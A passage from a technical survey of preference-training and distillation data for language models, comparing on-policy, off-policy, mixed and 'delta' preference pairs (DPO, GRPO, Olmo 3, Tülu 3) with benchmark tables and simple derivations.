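A developer can sample more attempts per problem, but going from 8 to 64 takes eight times the sampling compute, and at a 1% success rate more than half of the groups still contain only failures, with no contrast to learn from. Choosing better problems also has a limit. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that selection can only shift sampling to problems that already give a signal.

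The remaining option is to use solutions from a better source. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard problems, even with 16 attempts at each. When the model started from the opening of a reference solution, it could learn from a substantial share of the problems it had not solved.

The same limit is harder to notice with preference pairs, because a judge can nearly always pick a winner. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even an excellent judge can't get a useful signal from uninformative candidates. Another survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), says that sampling new pairs throughout training doesn't remove the limit, because the model may still rarely produce the desired behavior.

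*What Matters in Data for DPO?* includes a theorem that a DPO step doesn't change a good answer's probability if the answer never appears in the comparisons. In a real network that probability can still change, because all answers share the same weights and their probabilities must add up to one. But this change is a side effect, and the loss doesn't specifically push the good answer's probability up.

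### Both sources, in both orders

The experiment in which Llama 3 learned more from its own samples and Zephyr learned more from other models' answers also had a second round. Sun and colleagues tried the two sources in every order, drawing new samples from the model as it stood at the start of each round. The others' answers came from UltraFeedback, and PairRM, a small preference model, labeled all the pairs. The researchers also added Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. These are the length-controlled win rates against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0:

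| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Others' answers | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Others', then others' | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Others', then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then others' | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 again improved more from its own samples in the second round. Zephyr had first improved more from the other models' answers, but after that training, a second round on its own samples added 12.51 points, compared with 3.00 for a second round on the others' answers.

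Phi-2's win rate fell by 1.60 points when it was trained on its own samples. Its results are hard to interpret because a win rate near 5% on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, a model has learned little about the judge's preferences and rarely writes a good answer, so it needs diverse pairs. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already writes fairly good answers and benefits most from high-quality pairs. By this account, Llama 3 was in the second stage from the start, Phi-2 stayed in the first, and Zephyr moved from the first to the second after training on the other models' answers.

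To test whether diversity and quality were responsible, they trained Zephyr on a third set of pairs, sampled from Llama 3. Like UltraFeedback's answers, these didn't come from Zephyr, but both answers in each pair came from the same model. GPT-4 Turbo rated the Llama 3 answers above UltraFeedback's chosen answers, with a win rate of 59%. The table shows how many points Zephyr gained.

| Source of the pairs | First round | Second round, after UltraFeedback |
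|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3's samples | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr's own samples | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, Zephyr improved less than half as much from Llama 3's answers as from UltraFeedback's, even though Llama 3's were better, so answer quality can't explain the result. It is less clear whether diversity does. The researchers measured diversity as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers in a pair, which can be zero even when the answers share almost no words. UltraFeedback also paired answers from strong models with answers from weak ones, so its pairs may have differed more in quality too.

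The second round fits the account better, since Llama 3's answers overtook UltraFeedback's. But Zephyr's own samples beat Llama 3's by another four points, which suggests that training on answers Zephyr itself would give still helped.

### Whether the stages predict anything

The paper defines a stage by which source works better, so saying that Zephyr was in the injection stage only restates the result. A prediction needs a measurement before training, and Sun and colleagues propose one:

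1. Take about 2,000 prompts, with two of the model's own answers and two dataset answers to each.
2. Have the preference model compare each of the model's answers with each dataset answer.
3. If the model's answers win more than half of the comparisons, train on new samples. Otherwise, train on the dataset.

This takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO over the full dataset. Before training, Llama 3's answers won 62% of the comparisons, Zephyr's won 40% and Phi-2's won 23%. After Zephyr was trained on the other models' answers, it won 66%, and its own samples became the better source of training data.

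Across five models and three starting points for each, the test picked the better source 14 times out of 15. Nine of those successes involve Phi-2, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose win rates never reached 10% and whose two sources differed by at most 2.4 points. The one failure was Zephyr after a round of training on its own samples. It won 58% of the comparisons, but further training on the other models' answers then improved it by three points more than training on its own. The researchers attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's samples, which won only 46% of comparisons in a separate test. The measured quality therefore depends on the judge and on which dataset answers the samples are compared with.

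They also tried SLiC-HF, an older preference loss, with three of the models. The test was right in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, Llama 3 had trained on the other models' answers and won 66% of the comparisons, but training on its own samples then cut its AlpacaEval win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

So the test does predict, but it measures which source's answers the judge prefers, not how diverse they are. Its successes support the simpler rule of training on the source that writes better answers. The third dataset doesn't fit that rule. The judge would almost certainly have preferred Llama 3's answers to those of the untrained Zephyr, yet training on them improved Zephyr no more than training on its own samples did.

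Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the same model can be in different stages for different datasets and preference models. A developer who changes the dataset or the preference model therefore has to run the test again.

### Borrowing only the opening of an answer

Training answers can be both good and likely to come from the model being trained. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took the first two to eight tokens of an answer by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model, and had the model being trained write the rest. They sampled five such answers per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as a preference pair. They also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to keep the continuations close to what the model usually writes.

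They first looked at when a developer should use another model's whole answers. For a version of Mistral 7B that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, DPO on pairs of Qwen's answers worked significantly better than DPO on pairs of its own. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' result for Zephyr, but Zephyr is also a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, so the two results come from almost the same starting point. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had been through much more post-training, did better with their own answers.

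The results for Gemma include a fourth method, in which Gemma rewrote Qwen's complete answers in its own words. "Consistency" is the adjusted likelihood that WPO uses as a weight, and it is close to 1 for answers typical of the model.

| Training answers | Average reward | Consistency | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen's | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
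| Qwen's, rewritten by Gemma | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |
| Qwen's opening, continued by Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

Few experiments come this close to separating the effect of quality from that of likelihood. Qwen's answers and Gemma's rewrites received the same reward, but the rewrites were more likely under Gemma, and training on them led to a win rate 2.6 points higher on AlpacaEval. Gemma's own answers and its continuations were about equally likely, but the continuations received more reward, and training on them led to a win rate 3.5 points higher. The differences in reward look tiny because the reward model uses a narrow scale. A difference of 0.003 is about a fifth of the average gap between the chosen and rejected continuations.

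A few tokens at the start of an answer can change the rest of it. In one example, a model refused when asked to describe a specific event, but described one in detail when its answer had to begin "A few years ago". The opening led it to a kind of answer that it could write well but seldom produced. Most of the gain in reward came from the first ten tokens of the opening. Reward fell when the opening was longer than about 50 tokens, while consistency fell with each increase in length.

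The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because Wang and colleagues tuned its learning rate and opening length but used recommended settings for training on the model's own samples. The lower temperature doesn't explain the gain, since continuations at the higher temperature still reached 70.6%. Gemma also gained 5.0 and 7.3 points with two other sets of prompts, so the advantage is unlikely to be luck.

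The choice of outside model mattered much less when that model supplied only the openings of answers than when it supplied whole answers. Gemma scored 57.2% after training on complete answers from another model, Athene-70B, eleven points lower than after training on its own answers. When Gemma trained on its own continuations of Athene's openings, it scored 70.1%.

### How much depends on the chosen answer

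*What Matters in Data for DPO?* varied the two answers in a pair separately. It used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For each UltraFeedback prompt, it collected five answers and ranked them with a reward model. The results are averages of three runs. GSM8K is a test of grade-school mathematics with known answers.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K |
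|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |

Improving the chosen answer from low to best quality raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer moved it by no more than 2.9. But a better chosen answer also widens the quality gap between the two answers, so the researchers built more datasets to separate the two effects. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 when the chosen answers stayed the same.

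The paper also explains why the rejected answer might matter so little. Suppose the chosen answers come from a fixed outside source $\pi_c$ and the rejected ones are new samples from the current policy. When $\beta$ is small, the weight on each pair stays near one half, so the average update follows

$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_c}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

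The second term is zero because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own current outputs. That leaves the first term, which is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. In the experiment, the two methods did score similarly, with 37.6 for DPO and 35.8 for fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, and 19.0 and 18.7 on a smaller dataset.

The choice of rejected answer still matters. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), a study of models that act as counselors, used scripted bad answers as the rejected ones. The model learned to rank nearly 80% of the training pairs correctly but didn't change what it wrote, because DPO was lowering the probability of answers the model already avoided. Its behavior changed only when the researchers added its own failed answers. This supports the earlier suggestion that the rejected answer should come from the model itself. Unlike scripted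 failures, the model's own failures cancel on average in the formula, which leaves the push towards the chosen answers intact.

### Mixing the two sources

A small share of the model's own answers can therefore help even when most of the data comes from elsewhere. In the Tülu experiment, the researchers replaced 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model itself. This raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers were high-quality, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were low-quality. Doubling the share to 20% brought no further gain. The mixture also raised the GSM8K score slightly, from 80.8 to 82.2, but lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 58.6 to 56.7.

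Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, tested whether the better source of training answers depends on the task. They trained two Llama 3.1 models on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's answers or the model's own samples, and labeled both with the same reward model. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate after training on its own samples was 5.7 points higher in mathematics and 7.0 points higher in coding than after training on the dataset's answers, but 2.9 points lower in creative writing and 3.3 points lower in personal recommendations.

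They suggest that the model's own samples help most when a task has a right answer, and that open-ended tasks benefit from the wider range of responses in a dataset by many authors. This is plausible, but AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so each category is small. The mathematics result also comes from a language model's preferences between responses, with no check against correct answers.

Their remedy is to take half the data from each source and keep the total the same. The scores below are for training on UltraFeedback prompts. "Eight tests" is the average score on tests that don't need a judge.

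| Data | Llama 3.1 Instruct: AlpacaEval | Llama 3.1 Instruct: eight tests | Tülu 3 SFT: AlpacaEval | Tülu 3 SFT: eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others' answers | 27.9 | 61.7 | 14.2 | 60.0 |
| Own answers | 27.3 | 62.1 | 15.2 | 59.7 |
| Half of each | 29.4 | 63.1 | 20.6 | 61.1 |

The mixture also beat HyPO, which uses new samples only for its KL penalty. An even split worked better than the other proportions tested.

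Li and Khashabi also selected parts of UltraFeedback by four criteria: the answers' quality, their likelihood under the model, the quality gap within each pair, and how dissimilar the two answers were. Quality worked best when they kept 10% to 40% of the data. Mixing only the best 40% of the dataset with the model's own samples improved the results further. Likelihood, which should be a good criterion if closeness helps, worked less well than quality for choosing outside answers.

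We have no reason to expect one ratio to suit every model, and newer methods adjust it during training. *Bridging SFT and RL* (2026) describes a system that starts entirely on demonstrations and reduces their share as the model improves, until it settles at about 35%. Results from Zephyr and *OffSeeker* (2026) also support starting with demonstrations. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a research agent with eight billion weights on 33,000 records of stronger models searching the web, then ran DPO on about 21,000 pairs of the agent's own attempts. The second step raised its score on all six tests, for instance from 47.6 to 51.5 on GAIA, a test of multi-step questions. The researchers did not try the reverse order.

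A mixture can also combine sources within a single example, as the borrowed openings do. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) trained agents on four kinds of example, depending on whether the teacher or the student produced the earlier steps and which of them produced the start of the current step. Equal shares of all four worked better than dropping the all-teacher or the all-student examples. Raising the share of examples that combined teacher and student text from half to three quarters improved results further, but using only those examples worked less well than equal shares.

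Some developers already combine a model's own samples with outside answers in large-scale training. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes about 700,000 preference conversations built this way. When two candidates tied, the developers favored the model's own answer. For instruction following, they also had larger models revise the chosen answers with the CLAIR method.

### Stronger models and biased judges

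In most of these comparisons, at least some of the outside answers came from a stronger model. UltraFeedback includes answers from GPT-4, and Qwen2.5-72B is about eight times the size of Gemma. When such data wins, it may be because the answers are better. If the quality were equal, answers from a more distant source might have done worse than the model's own samples. The EuroLLM study by Zhang and colleagues had the opposite problem because its outside model was weaker.

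Athene's complete answers gave poor results, so a model's strength alone does not determine how useful its answers are for training. A fairer test would match the two sources for quality on every prompt, and the rewriting experiment with Gemma comes closest to that.

Judges are a harder problem, because AlpacaEval uses a version of GPT-4 to compare each response with one by GPT-4. A model may therefore score higher because it has picked up GPT-4's style from UltraFeedback. The reward models that choose the "best" training answers may also give that style higher scores. In that case, style accounts for part of the measured quality both when the training answers are chosen and when the trained model is evaluated.

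Tests with known answers suggest that these effects inflate the gains but don't account for all of them. In the Tülu experiment, better chosen answers added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 3.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1.1 on GSM8K. Mixing sources added 1.5 to 5.5 points on AlpacaEval over the better single source, and about one point on the eight tests that need no judge.

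### Variety lost through repeated self-training

Outside answers can become more useful as training goes on, because a model that keeps learning from itself may settle on one way of handling each problem. It then tends to solve a given problem nearly always or almost never, so more groups of its answers lack contrast. Its results can also get worse, as happened with R-Zero, a method in which a model writes mathematics problems and trains on solving them. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with four billion weights averaged 49.1 on mathematics tests after three rounds of R-Zero and 42.9 after five. A version that penalized recycled problems and repeated skills kept improving and reached 52.6.

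Training on outside answers can also reduce the variety of a model's outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two related lines of models through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The line trained for long reasoning lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on its own samples, while the line trained for ordinary instructions lost it during DPO. In both, the range of meanings shrank more than the range of wording, and the loss was greatest on easy tasks with one dominant way to solve them.

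When Li and Khashabi tried the simple remedy of sampling more varied responses from the model itself, the responses also got worse, and the win rate fell. Training on pairs sampled at an ordinary temperature of 1 gave Llama 3.1 a win rate of 26.9%. Raising the temperature to 3 lowered this to 26.2%, and prompting the model for a different response each time lowered it to 21.4%.

Variety is safer to pursue when a program can check the answers. In *Formal Disco* (2026), a Qwen coding model wrote programs with machine-checked proofs and trained on its own successes for five rounds. The system rewarded variety in four features, such as the length of the longest proof. By the last round, the model's programs were more varied than the Claude-written set it had started from, on every feature in every programming language except for proof length in one language.

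## Learning from the gap between two weaker answers

Answers from other models usually seem to help because they are better than the trained model's own. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) found that they can help even when they are worse. The researchers removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a public leaderboard, then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of the remaining answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the better answer in each pair lowered the model's average on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

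Learning from these pairs is the strongest challenge to the view that good preference data must come from near the model being trained. Closeness here depends on which model wrote the answers, and weaker models wrote both answers in each pair.

### What the hypothesis claims

Geng and colleagues claim that some natural preference pairs meet two conditions:

1. The chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes, so supervised fine-tuning on it does harm or at best no good.
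2. Preference training on the pair makes the model better than the chosen answer.

They first tested this on a feature they could count, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
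| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two taught it to write far more than three, until nearly every word was a heading. The last two rows show that the direction of the gap caused the change. A pair of answers with three and two headings contains no information about how many are enough, and the DPO loss keeps rewarding a wider difference between their implied scores. This tendency to keep going in the direction of the gap is what a developer wants for correctness, but it ruins answers when the gap is in headings, length or friendliness.

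A second test used pairs of answers that differed in general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, and DPO trained it to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Supervised fine-tuning on its own answers lowered the score by 1.2 points, and DPO with the preference reversed lowered it by 0.7. The gain is small, but no chosen answer was better than what the model could already write. Because the chosen answers were the model's own, this test supports learning from a gap but doesn't show that it works when both answers come from other models.

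### Why a gap can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, which they use as a simple model for answering yes-or-no questions. Each question is a list of random numbers $x$. A model is a list of weights $\theta$ of the same length, and it answers yes if the weighted sum $\theta \cdot x$ is positive. The weights $\theta^*$ give the right answer every time. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. A student that is right 80% of the time is 36° from $\theta^*$, and two teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time are 54° and 72° from it.

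The student trains to prefer the better teacher's answer, $y_c$, to the worse teacher's, $y_r$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is $(y - p)\,x$, where $p$ is the student's probability of yes. In the difference between the two answers, $p$ cancels, so each question moves the student's weights along

$$(y_c - y_r)\, x$$

Questions on which the teachers agree have no effect. Where they disagree, the better teacher is sometimes wrong. But it is right more often overall, so the helpful disagreements outnumber the harmful ones by 10% of all questions. Averaged over many questions, the update points along

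$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The better teacher's direction has a component of 0.59 along $\theta^*$, and the worse teacher's has 0.31. Their difference therefore has a component of 0.28 towards the truth, although both teachers are worse than the student. Supervised fine-tuning on the better teacher's answers would eventually pull the student down to that teacher's level of 70%.

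The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' mistakes. At first, these do harm only if they line up with the student's mistakes. This is rare in many dimensions, because random directions are almost perpendicular. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies can improve the student.

The improvement can be tiny, however. If all three models' mistakes are exactly perpendicular, the student peaks at 80.2%. Training about twice as long brings it back down to 80%, and training forever would leave it at 57%, worse than either teacher. If the two teachers' mistakes point in the same direction, most of those mistakes cancel in the difference, and the student can reach 87%. This suggests pairing models from the same family, which are likely to share mistakes, and stopping early.

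The proof uses a simpler loss than DPO, with no reference model and no weight that shrinks as the ranking improves. It shows that weak teachers can in principle improve a stronger student, but not how much a language model will gain.

### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues simplified the recipe for Tülu 3. The original team had collected answers to 271,000 prompts from strong models, and GPT-4o had scored them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took each pair of answers from a small model and an even smaller one in the same family. They always marked the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, so they needed no judge. When a 3B model wrote the chosen answers, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

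| Preference pairs | Average of 11 tests | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 84.2 | 32.8 |

Training on the best pairs of small-model answers worked as well as training on the original data. The Tülu 3 team had wanted some of the answers in that data to come from the model being trained, so this result is also evidence that such answers aren't essential.

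The Qwen 3B model has about the same average as the starting model, 57.5, but it is much stronger on MATH, a set of competition problems, where it scores 63.1 and the starting model 31.2. The trained model's rise to 42.6 on MATH may therefore simply come from learning from better answers. The pairs from Qwen 1.5B give a cleaner test because that model scores 66.2 on GSM8K, almost ten points below the starting model. Training on its answers still raised the trained model's GSM8K score by nearly four points.

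The recipe also raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when it was trained on its original preference data. SimPO, another preference loss, gained 5.2 points on the Qwen 3B pairs, one point less than DPO did.

The average score on six safety tests fell from 93.2 to 85.5 with the Qwen 3B pairs and to 87.3 with the original data. Most of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The Qwen 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, scoring 57.6 on resistance compared with 71.1. Geng and colleagues suspect that training a model to prefer the 3B model's answers therefore weakened its resistance too. The same pair of models can differ in a way that helps in mathematics and in a way that harms safety, and training on their answers teaches both differences.

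### How wide a gap, and how good a chosen answer

Geng and colleagues then built one dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Training on pairs with a wider average gap in score produced better models up to a gap of about 0.55 points, after which performance levelled off. Performance did not decline at larger gaps, although the information calculation for single labels had predicted that very large gaps would be less useful than moderate ones.

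Two datasets made Tülu worse than it was before training. Both had chosen answers from the 72B model and rejected answers from the 32B or 14B model. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell during training, as in likelihood displacement. Since even the rejected answers were much better than what Tülu usually wrote, DPO was suppressing good behavior.

The chosen answer still has to meet a minimum standard. When the chosen answers came from Qwen 1.5B, which is far weaker than the starting model, the gains were smaller than expected from the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the starting model's, improving them further added little. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat supervised fine-tuning on the 72B model's answers, though the starting model had already been fine-tuned on strong answers and may have had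 little left to gain from more of them.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* started from the same Tülu model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen answer matters much more than the gap. The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. In that study, improving the chosen answers helped far more on AlpacaEval than on tests with known answers, and AlpacaEval is only one of the eleven tests in Geng and colleagues' average. The gaps in that study may also have been wide enough already that widening them further made little difference.

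The larger model's answer does not have to be better in every pair. GPT-4o preferred it in 80.5% of the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B. Relabeling the pairs with GPT-4o's preferences gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 when the larger model's answer was always labeled as better.

### Preference training in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used the method for a full release, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). For the reasoning version, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. A development model with seven billion weights averaged 70.3 on ten tests before preference training. Further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

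Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on the same tests, well above the model being trained, so this is not a case of two weak answers. The team guesses that Qwen3 32B's answers were still worse than those the model had already been fine-tuned on. Either way, the model learned something from the contrast that it could not learn from imitation. DPO also raised the share of competition problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, so it did more than improve the success rate on problems the model could already sometimes solve.

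For the version that answers without long reasoning, the team compared several sources of pairs. The scores are averages of nine tests.

| Preference pairs | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Pairs made for the earlier OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Answers from newer models, judged by GPT-4.1 | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
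| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| The last two sources combined | 60.4 |

Pairs built with newer models and a better judge were no better than the old ones, probably because the newer models all wrote good answers, leaving little contrast within each pair. Deliberately making the rejected answers worse then added 2 points, which is direct evidence that the gap matters. The benefit of combining two sources is less certain, because about two thirds of the 2.8-point gain over the unjudged pairs came from one reasoning test, BIG-Bench Hard.

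Larger models tend to write longer answers, so the pairs taught the model to be wordy. To limit this in conversations, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. Too much training also did harm, as one would expect from the logistic-regression argument. Scores on AlpacaEval and a test of logic puzzles stopped improving after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition mathematics rose for longer.

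### What the gap consists of

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined what kind of gap between answers is needed, using Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, and solutions to mathematics problems. Training on pairs from two small models, with s1-7B's solutions preferred over s1-3B's, worked about as well as training on pairs of right and wrong solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Supervised fine-tuning on the s1-7B solutions made Nemotron-8B worse.

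They then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected solutions and used stronger and stronger models for the chosen ones. Scores on mathematics barely changed, but scores on science and coding rose steadily. A language model also rated each solution on five aspects of its reasoning. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in any one aspect worked about as well as training on all 16,500. The most consistent results came from selecting pairs by whether each step followed from the last.

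Lee and colleagues report a result that fits the hypothesis poorly. They built four sets of pairs from a single model's solutions, one for each combination of right and wrong as the preferred and rejected solution. Before this training, the model scored about 71.1 on mathematics. Training it to prefer right solutions to wrong ones raised the score to 73.0, but every other combination also raised it, to at least 71.9, even when wrong solutions were preferred to right ones. The researchers conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. Wrong solutions are unlikely to be better reasoned than right ones on average, so that explanation does not fit the reversed pairs well. Some of the gain may come from DPO on mathematical reasoning in general, regardless of which solution is preferred. This cannot explain Geng and colleagues' results, because their reversed pairs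 lowered performance.

### When two generators are too few

The most serious criticism is that a fixed pair of models differs in much more than quality. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) started with the preference data for a small OLMo 2 model. Many models had written the answers in that data, and a language model had judged them. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of one larger and one smaller model, repeating this for five such pairs. The table shows how many points each trained model gained on seven tests.

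| Trained model | Many models, with judge | One pair, average of five | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 3.18 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.83 | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 2.64 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Single pairs did worse than the judged data on all four models. On OLMo 2 1B, the model the data was designed for, single pairs lowered the average score on four tests by 0.14 points, while the judged data raised it by 4.80.

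Curci and colleagues blame habits that reveal which model wrote an answer. Suppose a feature such as bold text appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's answers and $p_r$ of the smaller one's. Someone who always picks the answer with bold text, and tosses a coin when both or neither have it, finds the chosen answer with probability

$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

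If 90% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones use bold text, then picking the answer with bold text, and guessing when both or neither have it, identifies the chosen answer 80% of the time. More data from the same two models does not weaken this shortcut. When many models write the answers and a judge chooses between them, a model that often uses bold text sometimes writes the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one, so the shortcut mostly averages out.

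Such habits were easy to find. Qwen3 4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B for 82% of prompts. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such difference in length and still gave poor results, but their answers could be told apart by formatting. A simple classifier using only the formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one of these pairs, and every time for another pair of models.

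It is well established that the shortcuts exist, but the evidence that they caused the poor results is weaker. During training, the models ranked single-pair data correctly about 27 percentage points more often than judged data. Curci and colleagues read this as a sign of shortcuts, but a wider gap in real quality would also make pairs easier to rank. They tested their explanation indirectly by drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge. This helped three of the four trained models, as the table shows, but it also changed the quality of the answers, and most of the difference in results between unjudged and judged data remained.

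The study did not test Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, the pair that matched Tülu 3. In that pair, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average, so the model could not have gained by learning to write more. The study did test Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, the models that Olmo 3 used. OLMo 2 1B gained 0.67 points from those pairs and 4.80 from the judged data. In the Olmo 3 experiment, the model gained 5.7 points from the Qwen3 pairs and 3.6 from the older judged pairs. The choice of generators therefore can't fully explain the different results. The trained models, prompts and tests all differed, and which data helps more can depend on what a model has already learned, as it did for Zephyr and Llama 3.

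### What remains of the case for on-policy pairs

These experiments refute the strict version of the on-policy view. Preference pairs can improve a model without including any of its own answers, even when the chosen answers are on average no better than its own. Such pairs can substitute for on-policy ones if the two answers differ clearly in something relevant, and not mostly in style.

These comparisons do not show that distant pairs are better than on-policy pairs with an equally clear gap, because none of them matched the two kinds of pairs by gap. Two samples from one model often differ little in quality, so pairs from a 3B and a 1.5B model may do well mainly because their gap is wider. A fair test would score the trained model's own samples with GPT-4o, keep pairs that differ by more than 0.55 points, and compare them with outside pairs that have the same gap and equally good chosen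 answers.

Answers from another model may still be ones that the model being trained was likely to write. Geng and colleagues compared their datasets by length, vocabulary and the similarity of the two answers, but not by how likely Tülu was to write them. A larger model could be quite likely to write the same plain answers as a small one, so the pairs may have been closer to Tülu's own outputs than their origin suggests.

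On-policy training still helped after training on distant pairs. In Olmo 3, the seven-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 72.7 after DPO on the Qwen pairs. Reinforcement learning on the model's own samples then raised the average to 74.1. Without the DPO step, reinforcement learning brought it to 71.9.

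## How different from the model a teacher should be

Preference training can work even when neither answer is worth copying, because the model learns from the difference between them. Distillation does require copying, since it trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. The student may struggle to learn from a teacher that works very differently, and may have nothing to learn from one that works in the same way. When the teacher writes the answers, closeness here means how likely the student is to give those answers itself. When the teacher only scores the student's answers, closeness means a low KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities.

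### Solutions written by eleven teachers

In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them with supervised fine-tuning. For *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang and colleagues collected solutions from 11 teachers, with between 4 and 671 billion weights, to 5,000 mathematics problems. They fine-tuned five students on each teacher's solutions separately, which gave 55 pairings, and averaged three runs per pairing.

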